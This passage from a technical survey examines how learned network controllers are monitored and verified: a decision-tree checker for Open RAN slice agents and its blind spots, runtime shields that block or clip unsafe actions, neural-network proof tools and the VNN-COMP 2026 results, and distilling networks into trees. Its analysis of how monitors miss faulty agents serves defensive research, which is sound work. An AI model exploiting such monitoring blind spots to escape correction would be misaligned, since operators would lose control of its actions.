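For each user, the checker predicts the slice from the data rate, the number of packets sent and the buffer size. The operator already knows the slice, so the prediction is useful only as a test. Soundrarajan and colleagues reason that an agent trained on all three slices allocates resources to each in a recognisable pattern. If a low-latency user normally has an almost empty buffer and the checker suddenly classifies that user as a broadband customer, either the traffic has changed or the agent may be neglecting the low-latency slice.

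A mismatch of this kind is one of three alarms, and it may point to a bias or error in what the agent learned. The second alarm signals drift, when a slice's measurements move away from their earlier range. The third signals conflict, when similar measurements at different times lead to different guesses. A fixed tree always makes the same guess from identical measurements, so unless someone has retrained the checker, a conflict means that two similar inputs fell on opposite sides of a threshold. That may be a fault in the checker rather than the agent.

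When verification fails, Soundrarajan and colleagues expect the operator's management software to update, withdraw or replace the agent, or to call in a person.

They trained the checker on less than 0.1% of the samples used to train the agent, to show that it could be lightweight. They then tested it on 10,000 examples per agent, about a third from each slice, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

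| User's actual slice | Recognised under the broadband agent | Recognised under the low-latency agent |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband | 81% | 98% |
| Machine-type | 82% | 87% |
| Low-latency | 81% | 87% |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 91% |

Soundrarajan and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' goals. The low-latency agent keeps buffers short, which produces clear patterns. The broadband agent has to make more trade-offs, and its broadband traffic partly overlaps with machine-type traffic.

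This explanation only partly fits the table. If the overlap between broadband and machine-type traffic were the only problem, the checker should have recognised low-latency users easily, but it also missed 19% of them under the broadband agent. Under the low-latency agent, nearly all the mistakes are confusions between machine-type and low-latency users, so the checker misses 13% of users in the slice where delays matter most.

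### What the accuracy scores measure

The scores show how well the checker can infer a user's slice from traffic measurements. Soundrarajan and colleagues did not inject any faulty decisions, so they could not measure how often the checker catches one.

The checker doesn't receive the agent's decision about the number of spectrum blocks or the scheduling rule. It can therefore detect a bad allocation only through its effects on later traffic, after some of the damage has happened. If the agent gives the low-latency slice far too little spectrum, the queue will grow and the user may start to look like someone in another slice. A smaller shortage might lengthen the queue without changing the checker's guess about which slice the user is in.

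A checker can also be highly accurate when the agent is bad, because it compares the agent's behaviour with its past behaviour and so cannot detect a fault that was there from the beginning. Suppose an agent had learned to always starve the low-latency slice. That slice's users would always have full buffers, a checker trained on those data would learn that full buffers mean "low-latency", and its accuracy could be excellent. The scores alone therefore cannot show that the agents operate robustly, which is what Soundrarajan and colleagues conclude from them.

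The 82% figure may also depend partly on artificial data. The broadband agent had few samples, so the researchers used CTGAN, a program that learns the patterns in a table and generates artificial rows, to bring the total to 10,000. The test set for this agent also contains 10,000 examples, so it probably includes many artificial ones. Some of the overlap between slices could then come from CTGAN and not from real traffic. CTGAN may also have left out unusual cases, the ones a checker most needs to handle.

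The checker may not be a single readable tree. Soundrarajan and colleagues call it a decision tree, but they trained it with XGBoost, which usually adds three trees per round when choosing among three classes, so 100 rounds would produce 300 trees. They limited the depth of the trees but do not say how many there are. If there are hundreds, an operator would need another tool to explain an alarm.

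Speed is less of a worry, although Soundrarajan and colleagues report no running times. The tree that Lu and colleagues distilled took a median of 45 microseconds per decision, and at most 110 microseconds for 99% of decisions. That tree performs a different task, but an ensemble a hundred times slower would still make 99% of its decisions within about 11 milliseconds, well under the 250 milliseconds available.

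### How many alarms would be false

Suppose an agent makes a decision every 250 milliseconds, or 14,400 an hour, and the checker classifies one user per decision and raises an alarm whenever its guess is wrong. If the agent is working properly, the published error rates of 18% and 9% would produce about 2,600 and 1,300 false alarms an hour, respectively. With ten users per decision, there would be ten times as many.

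Now suppose that one decision in a thousand is really faulty and that the checker catches 90% of these. The second figure is generous, since nobody has measured it. Write $p$ for the share of decisions that are faulty, $d$ for the share of faults caught and $f$ for the share of good decisions flagged by mistake. The share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

With $p=0.001$, $d=0.9$ and $f=0.18$, about 0.5% of the alarms would be genuine. An operator would get about 2,600 alarms an hour, of which about 13 would be genuine. Halving $f$ to 0.09 would raise the genuine share to about 1%. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the checker could flag only about 0.09% of good decisions, a rate 200 times lower than 18%.

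The operator could wait for three flags in a row before responding. If the mistakes were independent, an 18% error rate would produce only about 84 false alarms an hour, because $0.18^3$ is about 0.6%. But if a user's traffic looks ambiguous now, it will probably still look ambiguous a quarter of a second later, so mistakes are likely to come in runs. Waiting would also delay the response and miss faults that last for only one decision.

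A more promising use is to watch the hourly total. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 18%, the total would normally vary by only about 46 (one standard deviation) around 2,592. An increase of several hundred could therefore reveal that the traffic has drifted from the training data, provided the operator allows for ordinary changes over the day. This fits Soundrarajan and colleagues' remark that verification follows performance trends over time. Thirteen detected faults an hour, however, would be too few to distinguish from the normal variation.

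### From learned checkers to explicit rules

Soundrarajan and colleagues acknowledge that trees may oversimplify complex relationships among many features, and that the approach may not suit every AI application in Open RAN. They also acknowledge that the checker tests whether behaviour is consistent but offers no formal guarantee. They suggest combining trees with formal verification or with counterfactual reasoning, which examines how a change in the input would alter the output.

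Related work in 2026 has mostly gone in other directions. *SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include some of the slice checker's designers, presents a tool that explains an agent's behaviour in under a millisecond. The tool uncovered reward designs that led agents to adopt counterproductive policies, a fault that a checker trained on the agent's own behaviour could easily classify as normal. It explains decisions but does not guarantee them. *Agentic Open RAN* (2026), which cites the slice checker, presents a control system whose fast decisions are deterministic and auditable.

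Other groups use a shield, a program that blocks or changes an unacceptable action before it takes effect. Unlike the slice checker, a shield examines the decision itself. In *VeriRAN*, Basaran and Dressler (2026) built one from explicit rules for a controller that divides spectrum among broadband, low-latency and AI traffic. The low-latency slice must receive at least 25% of the resources, and no slice's share may change by more than 20 percentage points in one step. If the controller proposes 15% for the low-latency slice, the shield raises it. When the measurements look seriously abnormal, the shield blends the previous allocation with a cautious one that gives the low-latency slice 55%.

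In simulation, the low-latency slice missed its service target 0.40% of the time with the shield and 1.66% without it. The shield blocked 7.53% of actions and clipped 42.60%, so it seems to have changed about half of all decisions. That many interventions would be useless as alarms for a human operator, but as automatic corrections they reduced total throughput by only about 2%. An important limitation is that every controller received the same prepared sequence of states, so the results don't show how the corrections would affect later traffic.

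Lu and colleagues tested a shield on live traffic with 14 phones. The shield corrects actions that break fixed rules. It also uses a small neural network to estimate risk and, when the risk is high, repeats an action that worked in a similar situation. With the shield, users missed their throughput targets 3.6% of the time, compared with 17.6% without it, and missed their delay targets 0.6% of the time, compared with 15.8%. However, the researchers used the shield on formulas distilled from a network and did not report testing it on the network itself.

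None of these results is a proof, but *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that some formal guarantees fit inside the control loop. Several control programs, some driven by language models, propose performance targets for a base station. xTRUCE treats every proposal as untrusted and calculates the action itself. It may relax the targets, but it must not exceed physical limits, such as transmission power, or break the operator's fixed rules, such as a minimum data rate for protected users.

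The researchers tested it over the air with one cell, four devices and a decision every 100 milliseconds. The calculation took a median of 13.3 milliseconds. In 58 of 540 cases it took longer than the time allowed, and the system used a fallback action it had already verified. No action broke a limit, even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the proposals. A simpler method that only trimmed actions to the physical limits fell below the minimum data rate in up to 9.4% of the cases where its actions were physically possible.

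xTRUCE can do this quickly because it checks one action at one moment against known formulas. It never has to analyse a network's weights. The cost still grows with the size of the problem: in simulations with six cells and 30 users, the full calculation failed to finish within one second in 29% of cases. The guarantee also relies on a model of the radio system that treats the interference measured in the previous period as constant.

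These systems use explicit rules instead of the combination of learned trees and formal methods that Soundrarajan and colleagues proposed. But a rule that reserves 25% for the low-latency slice will accept an allocation of 30% even when the slice needs 50%. Basaran and Dressler partly address this by raising the minimum to 40% when the measurements look unusual. A learned slice checker could presumably trigger that increase. A false alarm would then take some bandwidth from other users, and a missed warning would still leave the low-latency slice with its guaranteed 25%.

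## The view that the network itself must be verified

As long as a network makes the decisions, a proof about another model doesn't by itself establish how the network behaves. Adding a checker doesn't solve this, because a checker doesn't prove anything. A proof about a stand-in model carries over to the network only with a bound on the maximum deviation between the two. That bound is partly a claim about the network, so establishing it requires verifying the network.

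Replacing the network with a tree closes the gap only for the work the tree takes over. In Atari Pong, that work did not include reading the images. On this view, engineers should run proof tools on the network itself. Researchers have held an annual competition for such tools since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) consider formal guarantees essential for certifying safety-critical systems, but they call network verification an open problem.

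### What a tree's labels leave out

Another argument is that readable models owe much of their clarity to the names on their parts. John Wentworth (2022) gives the example of a small causal diagram in a LessWrong forum post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. In the diagram, the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Replacing "season" and "sprinkler" with random strings would leave the model's answers unchanged, but a reader would no longer know what it was about. Wentworth thinks interpretability is the problem of connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world. He argues that we are no better at checking that a node labelled "tree" really tracks trees than at checking the same thing for a neuron.

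The post doesn't discuss decision trees, but its argument also applies to them. A test such as "distance below 30 metres" is easy to read because someone else has already produced a number that measures distance.

Several people disagreed in the comments. A program-synthesis researcher cited VIPER as a counterexample and said that tracing a decision back through a tree counts as a victory over neural networks. Another commenter answered that a tree imitating the language model GPT-3 would still be very hard to predict in new situations. Others said trees have a clear advantage in showing how a model's parts produce its output, but may have none in showing whether the labels match the world. One reply pointed out that labels in hand-built systems often have simple sources, such as a calendar for the season or a valve sensor for whether the sprinkler is on. A deep network may learn to override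 the sensor when other evidence contradicts it, which could make the network more accurate but also harder to predict.

A later review of Wentworth's post accepts the main point but finds the title too strong. A model that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a network that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable.

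Size matters more than labels for verification because a proof tool never uses the labels. Renaming the features of the brake tree would not make its proof any longer. But concluding from a proof that the car will brake for real obstacles requires accurate labels, whether the proof is about a tree or a network. Wentworth's argument is therefore a better reason to verify the whole system, including whatever measures the distance, than to prefer networks to trees.

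Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, prove a related result about explanations. Suppose a small tree classifies images of digits as 0 or 1. A program can quickly find a set of pixels that settles the tree's answer whatever the other pixels show, and that contains no unnecessary pixels. This explanation also covers unrealistic images, such as those where the other pixels show part of a cat. Limiting it to realistic images of digits requires a way to judge which images are realistic, and this may take a neural network. Finding the explanation then becomes NP-hard even though the classifier is still the same small tree, which means that every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

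### How the proof tools work

Reluplex, the tool that Bastani and colleagues ran on Pong, treats each ReLU unit as a choice between two cases. Either the unit's input is negative and its output is zero, or its output equals its input. Once every unit has a case, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which a standard algorithm can solve exactly. But 30 units have about a billion combinations of cases, and 300 have about $2\times10^{90}$. Reluplex therefore splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, and often avoids most of the splits.

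Tools in the CROWN family calculate lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the first layer, use these to bound the next layer, and continue to the output. If the output bounds satisfy the property, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases and calculates tighter bounds for each one.

The two-unit network for exclusive-or is small enough to do by hand:

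$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad y=h_1+h_2$$

Let both inputs take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, goes as follows:

1. Both $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$ lie between −1 and 1.
2. After the ReLU, $h_1$ and $h_2$ therefore lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum $y$ lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is too high to prove the property, but $y$ never exceeds 1. The calculation allowed both units to reach 1 together, which would require $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$ both to equal 1. Splitting on the first unit removes this impossible combination. If $x_1-x_2$ is at least zero, then $h_2=0$ and $y=h_1\le1$. If it is negative, then $h_1=0$ and $y=h_2\le1$. The property therefore holds for every input.

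CROWN can prove this without a split, because it carries linear formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0,z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$. Applying this to both units gives

$$y\le\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}=1$$

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact. In larger networks the bounds are rarely this tight. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, therefore adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds automatically and tightens them further using the conditions from earlier splits.

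Small sets of inputs are much easier to handle. Suppose $x_1$ is 0.9 and $x_2$ is 0.1, and each may change by up to 0.1. Then $x_1-x_2$ stays between 0.6 and 1, so the first unit is always active and the second is always zero. Interval bounds then give the exact range of $y$, 0.6 to 1, without splitting into cases. Researchers call this kind of property local robustness, meaning that small changes to one known input must not change the answer.

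No method is fast on every problem. Verification is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks, as Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* A single decision tree avoids this worst case, though large tree ensembles do not. In practice, exact encodings like Reluplex's work only for small and medium-sized networks, while bound propagation combined with splitting can handle much larger ones.

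### The size of network that tools can handle

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition, up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on six of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe.

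| Task | Weights in each network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
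| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16 but proved nothing about traffic-sign networks roughly a hundred times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves the verifier only one case to consider for most units. The traffic-sign networks round many of their internal values to plus or minus one, so a tiny change can flip a value from one to the other.

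The controller results are more relevant to the case for trees. In another benchmark, the designers built the physics of each control task into the network along with the policy, so a proof covers how the system moves as well as what the policy does. These tasks have two to six state variables, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. Cart-pole has four state variables. For tasks of that size, engineers can no longer justify switching to a tree by saying that networks can't be verified.

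A benchmark on taxiing aircraft shows how network verification can also support using a simple model in place of a network. The network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers approximated it with a set of linear formulas, each for a different region, and asked whether the network's output always stays within a fixed margin of the formula's. To include the camera, they placed in front of the controller an image-generating network that takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving that the output stayed within the margin in 59 and finding a counterexample in the other. A proof tool can therefore bound the deviation between a network and a simple model, at least for a combined network of 203,000 weights with four inputs. The result depends on how closely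 the generated images resemble what the camera would see.

Verification tools can make mistakes, and a claimed proof is harder to check than a counterexample, which engineers can test by running the network on it. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such penalty, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. However, ACT had ten penalties on other benchmarks, and the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed most images with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose faulty tools.

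Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check, much like the certificates that Namjoshi and Zuck's compiler produces. Writing a tool has also become quicker. Two researchers used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to create Vibecheck in two months, and it came second with no penalties.

### Networks with limited interactions

Designers can also make a network easier to analyse by restricting which features it may combine. Refaeli and colleagues study networks of the form

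$$F(x)=b+\sum_{T\in\mathcal H} f_T(x_T)$$

Each $T$ is a small set of features, $x_T$ contains their values, $f_T$ is a small neural network and $b$ is a constant. The model outputs "yes" if $F(x)$ is at least zero. The model's order is the size of the largest $T$. A model of order 1 is a neural additive model, and one of order 2 can also use pairs of features. Refaeli and colleagues call the general version an any-order neural additive model.

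They look for features that are enough to settle a given answer. A set of features is a sufficient explanation if, while those features stay fixed, no allowed change to the others can alter the answer. The full set always qualifies, so the aim is to find the smallest such set and prove that it is sufficient.

Without interactions this is fairly easy. Suppose $F(x)=5$, and changing each of three features could lower the score by at most 1, 2 and 6. If the first two vary, the score falls by at most 3 and the answer stays "yes". If the third varies as well, the score could fall by 9 and the answer could change. The smallest explanation is the third feature alone. A proof tool can bound each feature's effect separately, so the number of verification queries grows only linearly with the size of the model.

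This fails when features interact, because the effect of varying one feature can depend on which others vary. Refaeli and colleagues prove that at some constant order of interaction the problem becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, as hard as it is for unrestricted networks. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" Here the choice is a set of features to fix, and the responses are all possible changes to the other features. Under standard assumptions, the worst case requires exponentially many verification queries, each of which is NP-hard.

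The proof translates logical formulas into these models. In a formula such as "(A and B) or (C and D)", each bracket becomes a component that equals 1 when its conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With $b$ set to −0.5, the score is positive exactly when at least one bracket is true. The order of the model is the number of conditions in the longest bracket, so a hard problem about formulas with short brackets becomes a hard problem about low-order models. The theorem doesn't specify the order at which the problem becomes hard, so it doesn't show that pairs are enough to make it hard.

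Either of two conditions makes the problem manageable again. The first is a stricter definition of an explanation, which Refaeli and colleagues call strong sufficiency. Under this definition, if two components share a feature that may vary, the feature can take a different value in each, even though it has only one value in a real input. Their example has three bits, $x=(1,0,1)$, and two components that share $x_2$. The proposed explanation fixes $x_1$ and $x_3$, and $b=0$.

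| Value of $x_2$ | $f_{12}$ | $f_{23}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both components | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in both components | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 in $f_{12}$, 1 in $f_{23}$ | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Only the first two rows can actually occur, and both give a positive score, so the explanation is sufficient. It still fails the stricter test, strong sufficiency, because of the impossible third row. Strong sufficiency can therefore reject a sufficient explanation, though it never accepts an insufficient one. Using the stricter test lets the tool bound each component separately, and an optimiser then finds the smallest set that passes.

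The second condition is sparsity. The method merges components that share features, directly or through a chain of other components, and requires every merged group to be small. In the example, both components merge into one group of three bits with only one copy of $x_2$, so the impossible row disappears and the explanation passes. Merged groups never share features, so the lowest score over a box of inputs is $b$ plus the sum of the groups' lowest values. A tool can find those values one group at a time, which should also help with ordinary safety properties.

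Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine datasets, using models with pairs of features. They compared the methods with two greedy ones that start with all the features and drop one at a time whenever α,β-CROWN can prove the answer will not change. With sparse models, the new method found the smallest explanations on average for all nine datasets and was the fastest on seven. On HELOC, a credit dataset with 22 features, its explanations averaged about five features, compared with 12 and 14 for the greedy methods. Under strong sufficiency, it found the smallest explanations on only four datasets but was the fastest on eight.

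The accuracy gains from adding pairs are smaller. The table gives test accuracy and the average number of features per explanation for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | No interactions | Sparse pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 86.2%, 1.2 features | 87.8%, 1.3 features | 88.9%, 1.6 features |
| COMPAS | 66.5%, 3.7 features | 68.0%, 2.6 features | 67.4%, 6.6 features |
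| Heart Disease | 85.3%, 2.9 features | 85.3%, 2.5 features | 85.3%, 3.8 features |

Explanations soon take much longer to compute as interactions get larger. On Bike Sharing, a dataset about bicycle hire, sparse models reached 91.6% accuracy at order 2, 91.8% at order 3 and 93.0% at order 4. The average time per explanation rose from four minutes at order 2 to 15 minutes at order 3. At order 4, only 32% of cases produced a usable explanation within the one-hour limit.

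The group also trained ordinary deep networks, detected their most important interactions and built sparse models from those interactions alone. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on Diabetes and from 86.9% to 83.6% on Heart Disease. Because the test sets were small, these losses amount to only four patients and two patients, respectively. The computation finished for every explanation, and no merged group had more than four features. But the proofs apply to the sparse models, not the original networks, so someone who insists on verifying the deployed model would have to deploy the sparse one.

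### The reply from the other side

Supporters of trees and checkers can answer that a proof about the right model is of limited use if it covers the wrong property. Most of the competition's image benchmarks test local robustness. In the vision-transformer benchmark, each colour value may change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Such a proof covers only images very close to one picture, and it doesn't show that the original answer was correct. To prove that a car will brake for every pedestrian, an engineer would have to describe all images of pedestrians in a form that a proof tool can use.

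Refaeli and colleagues' explanations are mostly local too. In the main experiments, continuous features could vary by only a tenth of a standard deviation. On Heart Disease, letting them vary over their full range increased the average explanation under strong sufficiency from about four of the 13 features to eight.

Making a network easier to verify can reduce its accuracy, as can replacing it with a tree. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate of them classified 85.4% of test images correctly, compared with 93.8% for the teachers in Urban and colleagues' experiments. A different classifier had the highest share of images both classified correctly and proved robust, at 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, no classifier exceeded 35.5%. Even for networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN failed to settle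 5% of 60,000 robustness questions within 1,000 seconds each.

The gap in scale is even larger. The competition's vision transformers had two or three layers and classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. GPT-3, a transformer from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Refaeli and colleagues acknowledge that existing verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. For a language model, it is also unclear what anyone would prove, because nobody has formally defined a harmful or misleading answer, and training a tree to imitate the model would not supply a definition.

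## How large a tree must be to reproduce what a network computes

Proof tools cannot yet handle the largest networks, so a tree that reproduced a network's outputs would be useful if it were small enough to check. This raises three separate questions: whether any tree reproduces the outputs, whether a small one does, and whether a program can find it in a reasonable time.

### Parity and diagonal boundaries

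If every feature is yes-or-no, a tree can reproduce the network exactly by testing every feature and giving each combination its own leaf. With $n$ features this takes $2^n$ leaves, and some functions need that many.

The standard example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the $n$ input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tree reaches a leaf after testing fewer than $n$ bits. Flipping an untested bit changes the parity but not the leaf, so the leaf's answer is wrong for exactly half of the inputs that reach it. An exact tree must therefore test every bit on every path, which requires $2^n$ leaves, or 1,048,576 for $n=20$.

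Allowing a few errors barely reduces the size of the tree. A tree that is right on 99% of inputs still needs a separate leaf for 98% of the combinations, because it gets only half of the others right. For 20 bits, that is more than a million leaves, and a program that learns the tree from examples would need at least one example for each.

A small network can compute the same function. Two ReLU units compute the exclusive-or of two bits, so a network can pair up the 20 bits, pair up the results and continue until one value is left. This takes 40 hidden units in five layers. A single hidden layer of 20 units is also enough, because parity depends only on how many bits are 1. The 20 units can produce a zigzag that equals 0 at every even count and 1 at every odd count. The tree must be so large because of the kind of test it uses. If its tests could use the number of ones, it would need only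 21 leaves, one for each possible count.

Continuous features cause similar trouble when the boundary between two answers is slanted. Suppose a network outputs "yes" on the unit square whenever $x_1>x_2$. A single linear test, $x_1-x_2>0$, reproduces this exactly, but a tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Suppose the tree divides $x_1$ into $k$ equal bins and splits each bin once on $x_2$, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the bin. The tree then has $2k$ leaves. In each bin it is wrong on two triangles with a total area of $1/(4k^2)$, so its error over the whole square is $1/(4k)$, and reducing that to 1% takes 25 bins and 50 leaves.

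Fifty leaves is manageable, but the count grows quickly as features are added. The table shows the same layout for rules that compare one feature with the average of the others.

| The network answers "yes" when | Bins per feature | Leaves for at most 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ is below $x_1$ | 25 | 50 |
| $x_3$ is below the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 17 | 578 |
| $x_4$ is below the average of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 14 | 5,488 |

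A better layout might need fewer leaves, but a single linear test is exact in all three cases. Slanted boundaries are also common in control. For example, a sensible braking rule compares the car's speed with the distance it has left.

### When a limited depth is enough

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, give a general account of how the answer depends on the allowed tests. They take a yes-or-no classifier and a class of tests, and look for a tree built from those tests that disagrees with the classifier on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The tree may be different for each $\varepsilon$ and each distribution of inputs. They prove that exactly one of the following holds:

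- For some distribution, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the classifier.
- Some tree gets as close as desired on every distribution, but no formula based on $\varepsilon$ alone limits how deep it must be.
- A single constant limits the depth for every distribution and every $\varepsilon$.

There is no case between the last two. If the required depth has a limit that grows as the permitted error shrinks, it also has a constant limit. This holds when the class of tests has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexibly a class can label points. Single-feature tests and linear tests both meet this condition. For more flexible classes, the depth grows at most with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$.

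Bressan and colleagues illustrate the three cases with a classifier that answers "yes" inside a ball of radius 1. If every test uses the same coordinate, a tree cannot separate a point inside the ball from a point outside it with the same value of that coordinate. If the tests can be linear in any direction, trees can approximate the ball, but they should need more and more tests as the data get closer to its surface. If no input lies at a distance between 1 and $1+\mu$ from the centre, a solid with flat faces can surround the ball with its surface inside this gap, and a tree can test the faces one after another. The number of faces depends only on the dimension and on $\mu$.

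Even with that constant bound, the tree may be far too large for anyone to read. In two dimensions with a gap of 1%, a 23-sided polygon is enough. In 20 dimensions, even with a gap of 10%, the solid needs more than 30 million faces, because each face can cut off only a tiny part of the outer sphere. Parity of 20 bits is also a constant-depth case, since a depth of 20 is always enough, but its tree has over a million leaves.

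The diagonal boundary with single-feature tests belongs to the case with no depth limit. Suppose 1,000 pairs of points lie at regular intervals along the diagonal, with the two points of each pair just on opposite sides of it. A 50-leaf tree has 49 tests, and each test can separate at most one pair. The tree gets one point wrong in every pair it fails to separate, so it makes at least 951 mistakes on these 2,000 points, an error rate of 47.6%, although the best staircase was wrong on only 1% of the square. A low average error is therefore a poor guide to how a tree behaves close to the boundary.

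The proof of the constant-depth case also shows why the tree can be so large. If, for every distribution, some shallow tree does at least slightly better than guessing, then for any finite sample, a majority vote of a fixed number of such trees can classify every point correctly. Bressan and colleagues turn the vote into a single tree by replacing every leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, every leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on. The final leaves hold the majority answers. With 101 trees of depth 3, the combined tree has a depth of 303 and up to $8^{101}$ leaves, or about $10^{91}$. An ensemble that fits in a small file can therefore become a tree too large for any computer to store, at least when built this way.

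### Why greedy programs miss small trees

Bressan and colleagues deliberately leave aside how to find the tree. Greedy programs such as CART, which VIPER uses, pick one test at a time, and on exclusive-or no first test scores better than another. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) gives an example with two continuous features. The greedy program picks its first split at random, and a two-level tree then almost certainly makes mistakes. Given the right first split, the same program finds a perfect two-level tree.

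This gets much worse when the two relevant features are among many irrelevant ones. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that the number of examples greedy trees need then grows exponentially with the number of features. With 501 features and 8.4 million examples, the expected squared error of a greedy tree is still at least 90% of the error from always predicting the average. This is because each level of tests divides the data, so 8.4 million examples run out after about 23 levels, and 23 nearly random picks from 501 features have only about a 9% chance of including either of the two that matter.

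Greedy programs do much better when a complicated interaction comes with simpler ones. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cite a proof that decision trees can learn "staircase" functions such as

$$f=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$$

If each feature is coded as +1 or −1, changing $x_1$ from −1 to +1 raises the average of the staircase function $f$ from −1 to +1, so a greedy program tests $x_1$ first. Where $x_1=1$, $f$ becomes $1+x_2+x_2x_3$. Now $x_2$ affects the average, and once the program has tested $x_2$, so does $x_3$. The last term alone, $x_1x_2x_3$, is three-bit parity, and no single feature changes its average. A tree with eight leaves can compute either function exactly, but if there are many irrelevant features, a greedy program can reliably find only the tree for $f$.

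Distilling a network has an advantage over learning from data, because you can run the network on any input. If a network computes the exclusive-or of two features among 501, you can run it on one input and then flip each feature in turn. Only the two relevant features change the output, so 502 runs identify them. Neither CART nor VIPER tests features this way, and a greedy program would still be close to guessing after 8.4 million random examples.

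Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, notes that known methods of this kind work for any network that depends on only a few of its inputs. Larger trees are harder to recover, and the problem is NP-hard in general, even when one can run the network on any input.

### Recovering a tree from the network's internal values

Boix-Adserà avoids this obstacle by also using the outputs of the network's hidden units. The method requires yes-or-no inputs and a network that already computes a small tree, though the tree isn't visible in the network's weights. The hidden units must also encode the tree's steps in a simple way.

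Take the brake tree with two yes-or-no features, "near" and "fast". The path to the braking leaf has the condition "near and fast". There has to be a fixed weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs that equals 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise, and its weights must not be too large. The same has to hold for every path that starts at the top of the tree, including paths that stop partway. Researchers call the broader idea, that networks encode meaningful features as weighted sums of their internal values, the linear representation hypothesis. The method then works as follows:

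1. Start with the empty condition, which is always true.
2. Extend it by one feature in every possible way, such as "near" or "not near".
3. For each extended condition, try to fit a weighted sum of the hidden units that reproduces it, and discard the condition if the fit is poor.
4. Extend the surviving conditions by another feature and repeat until they are as long as the tree is deep.
5. From all the conditions found, assemble the tree that agrees with the network most often.

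Without step 3, the search would soon become impossible. With 100 features, there are about 2.5 billion conditions of up to five features. Boix-Adserà proves that a network can encode only a limited number of them with small weights, so the search can discard most of them early. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the number of hidden units, the size of the tree and the size of the weights. For other distributions, it also grows with $2^r$, where $r$ is the depth of the tree.

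To test the method, Boix-Adserà generated random trees over 100 features, trained a five-layer network on examples labelled by each tree, and tried to recover the tree from the network. The test used five networks for each tree depth.

| Depth of the original tree | Networks with 100% agreement | Conditions tried per network | Share of all possible conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 2,141 | 10.7% |
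| 3 | 5 of 5 | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 539,362 | 0.02% |

The remaining depth-5 tree agreed with its network on 97% of inputs. The method needs that much searching at depth 5, because agreement was only 69% to 81% with about 8,000 conditions per network.

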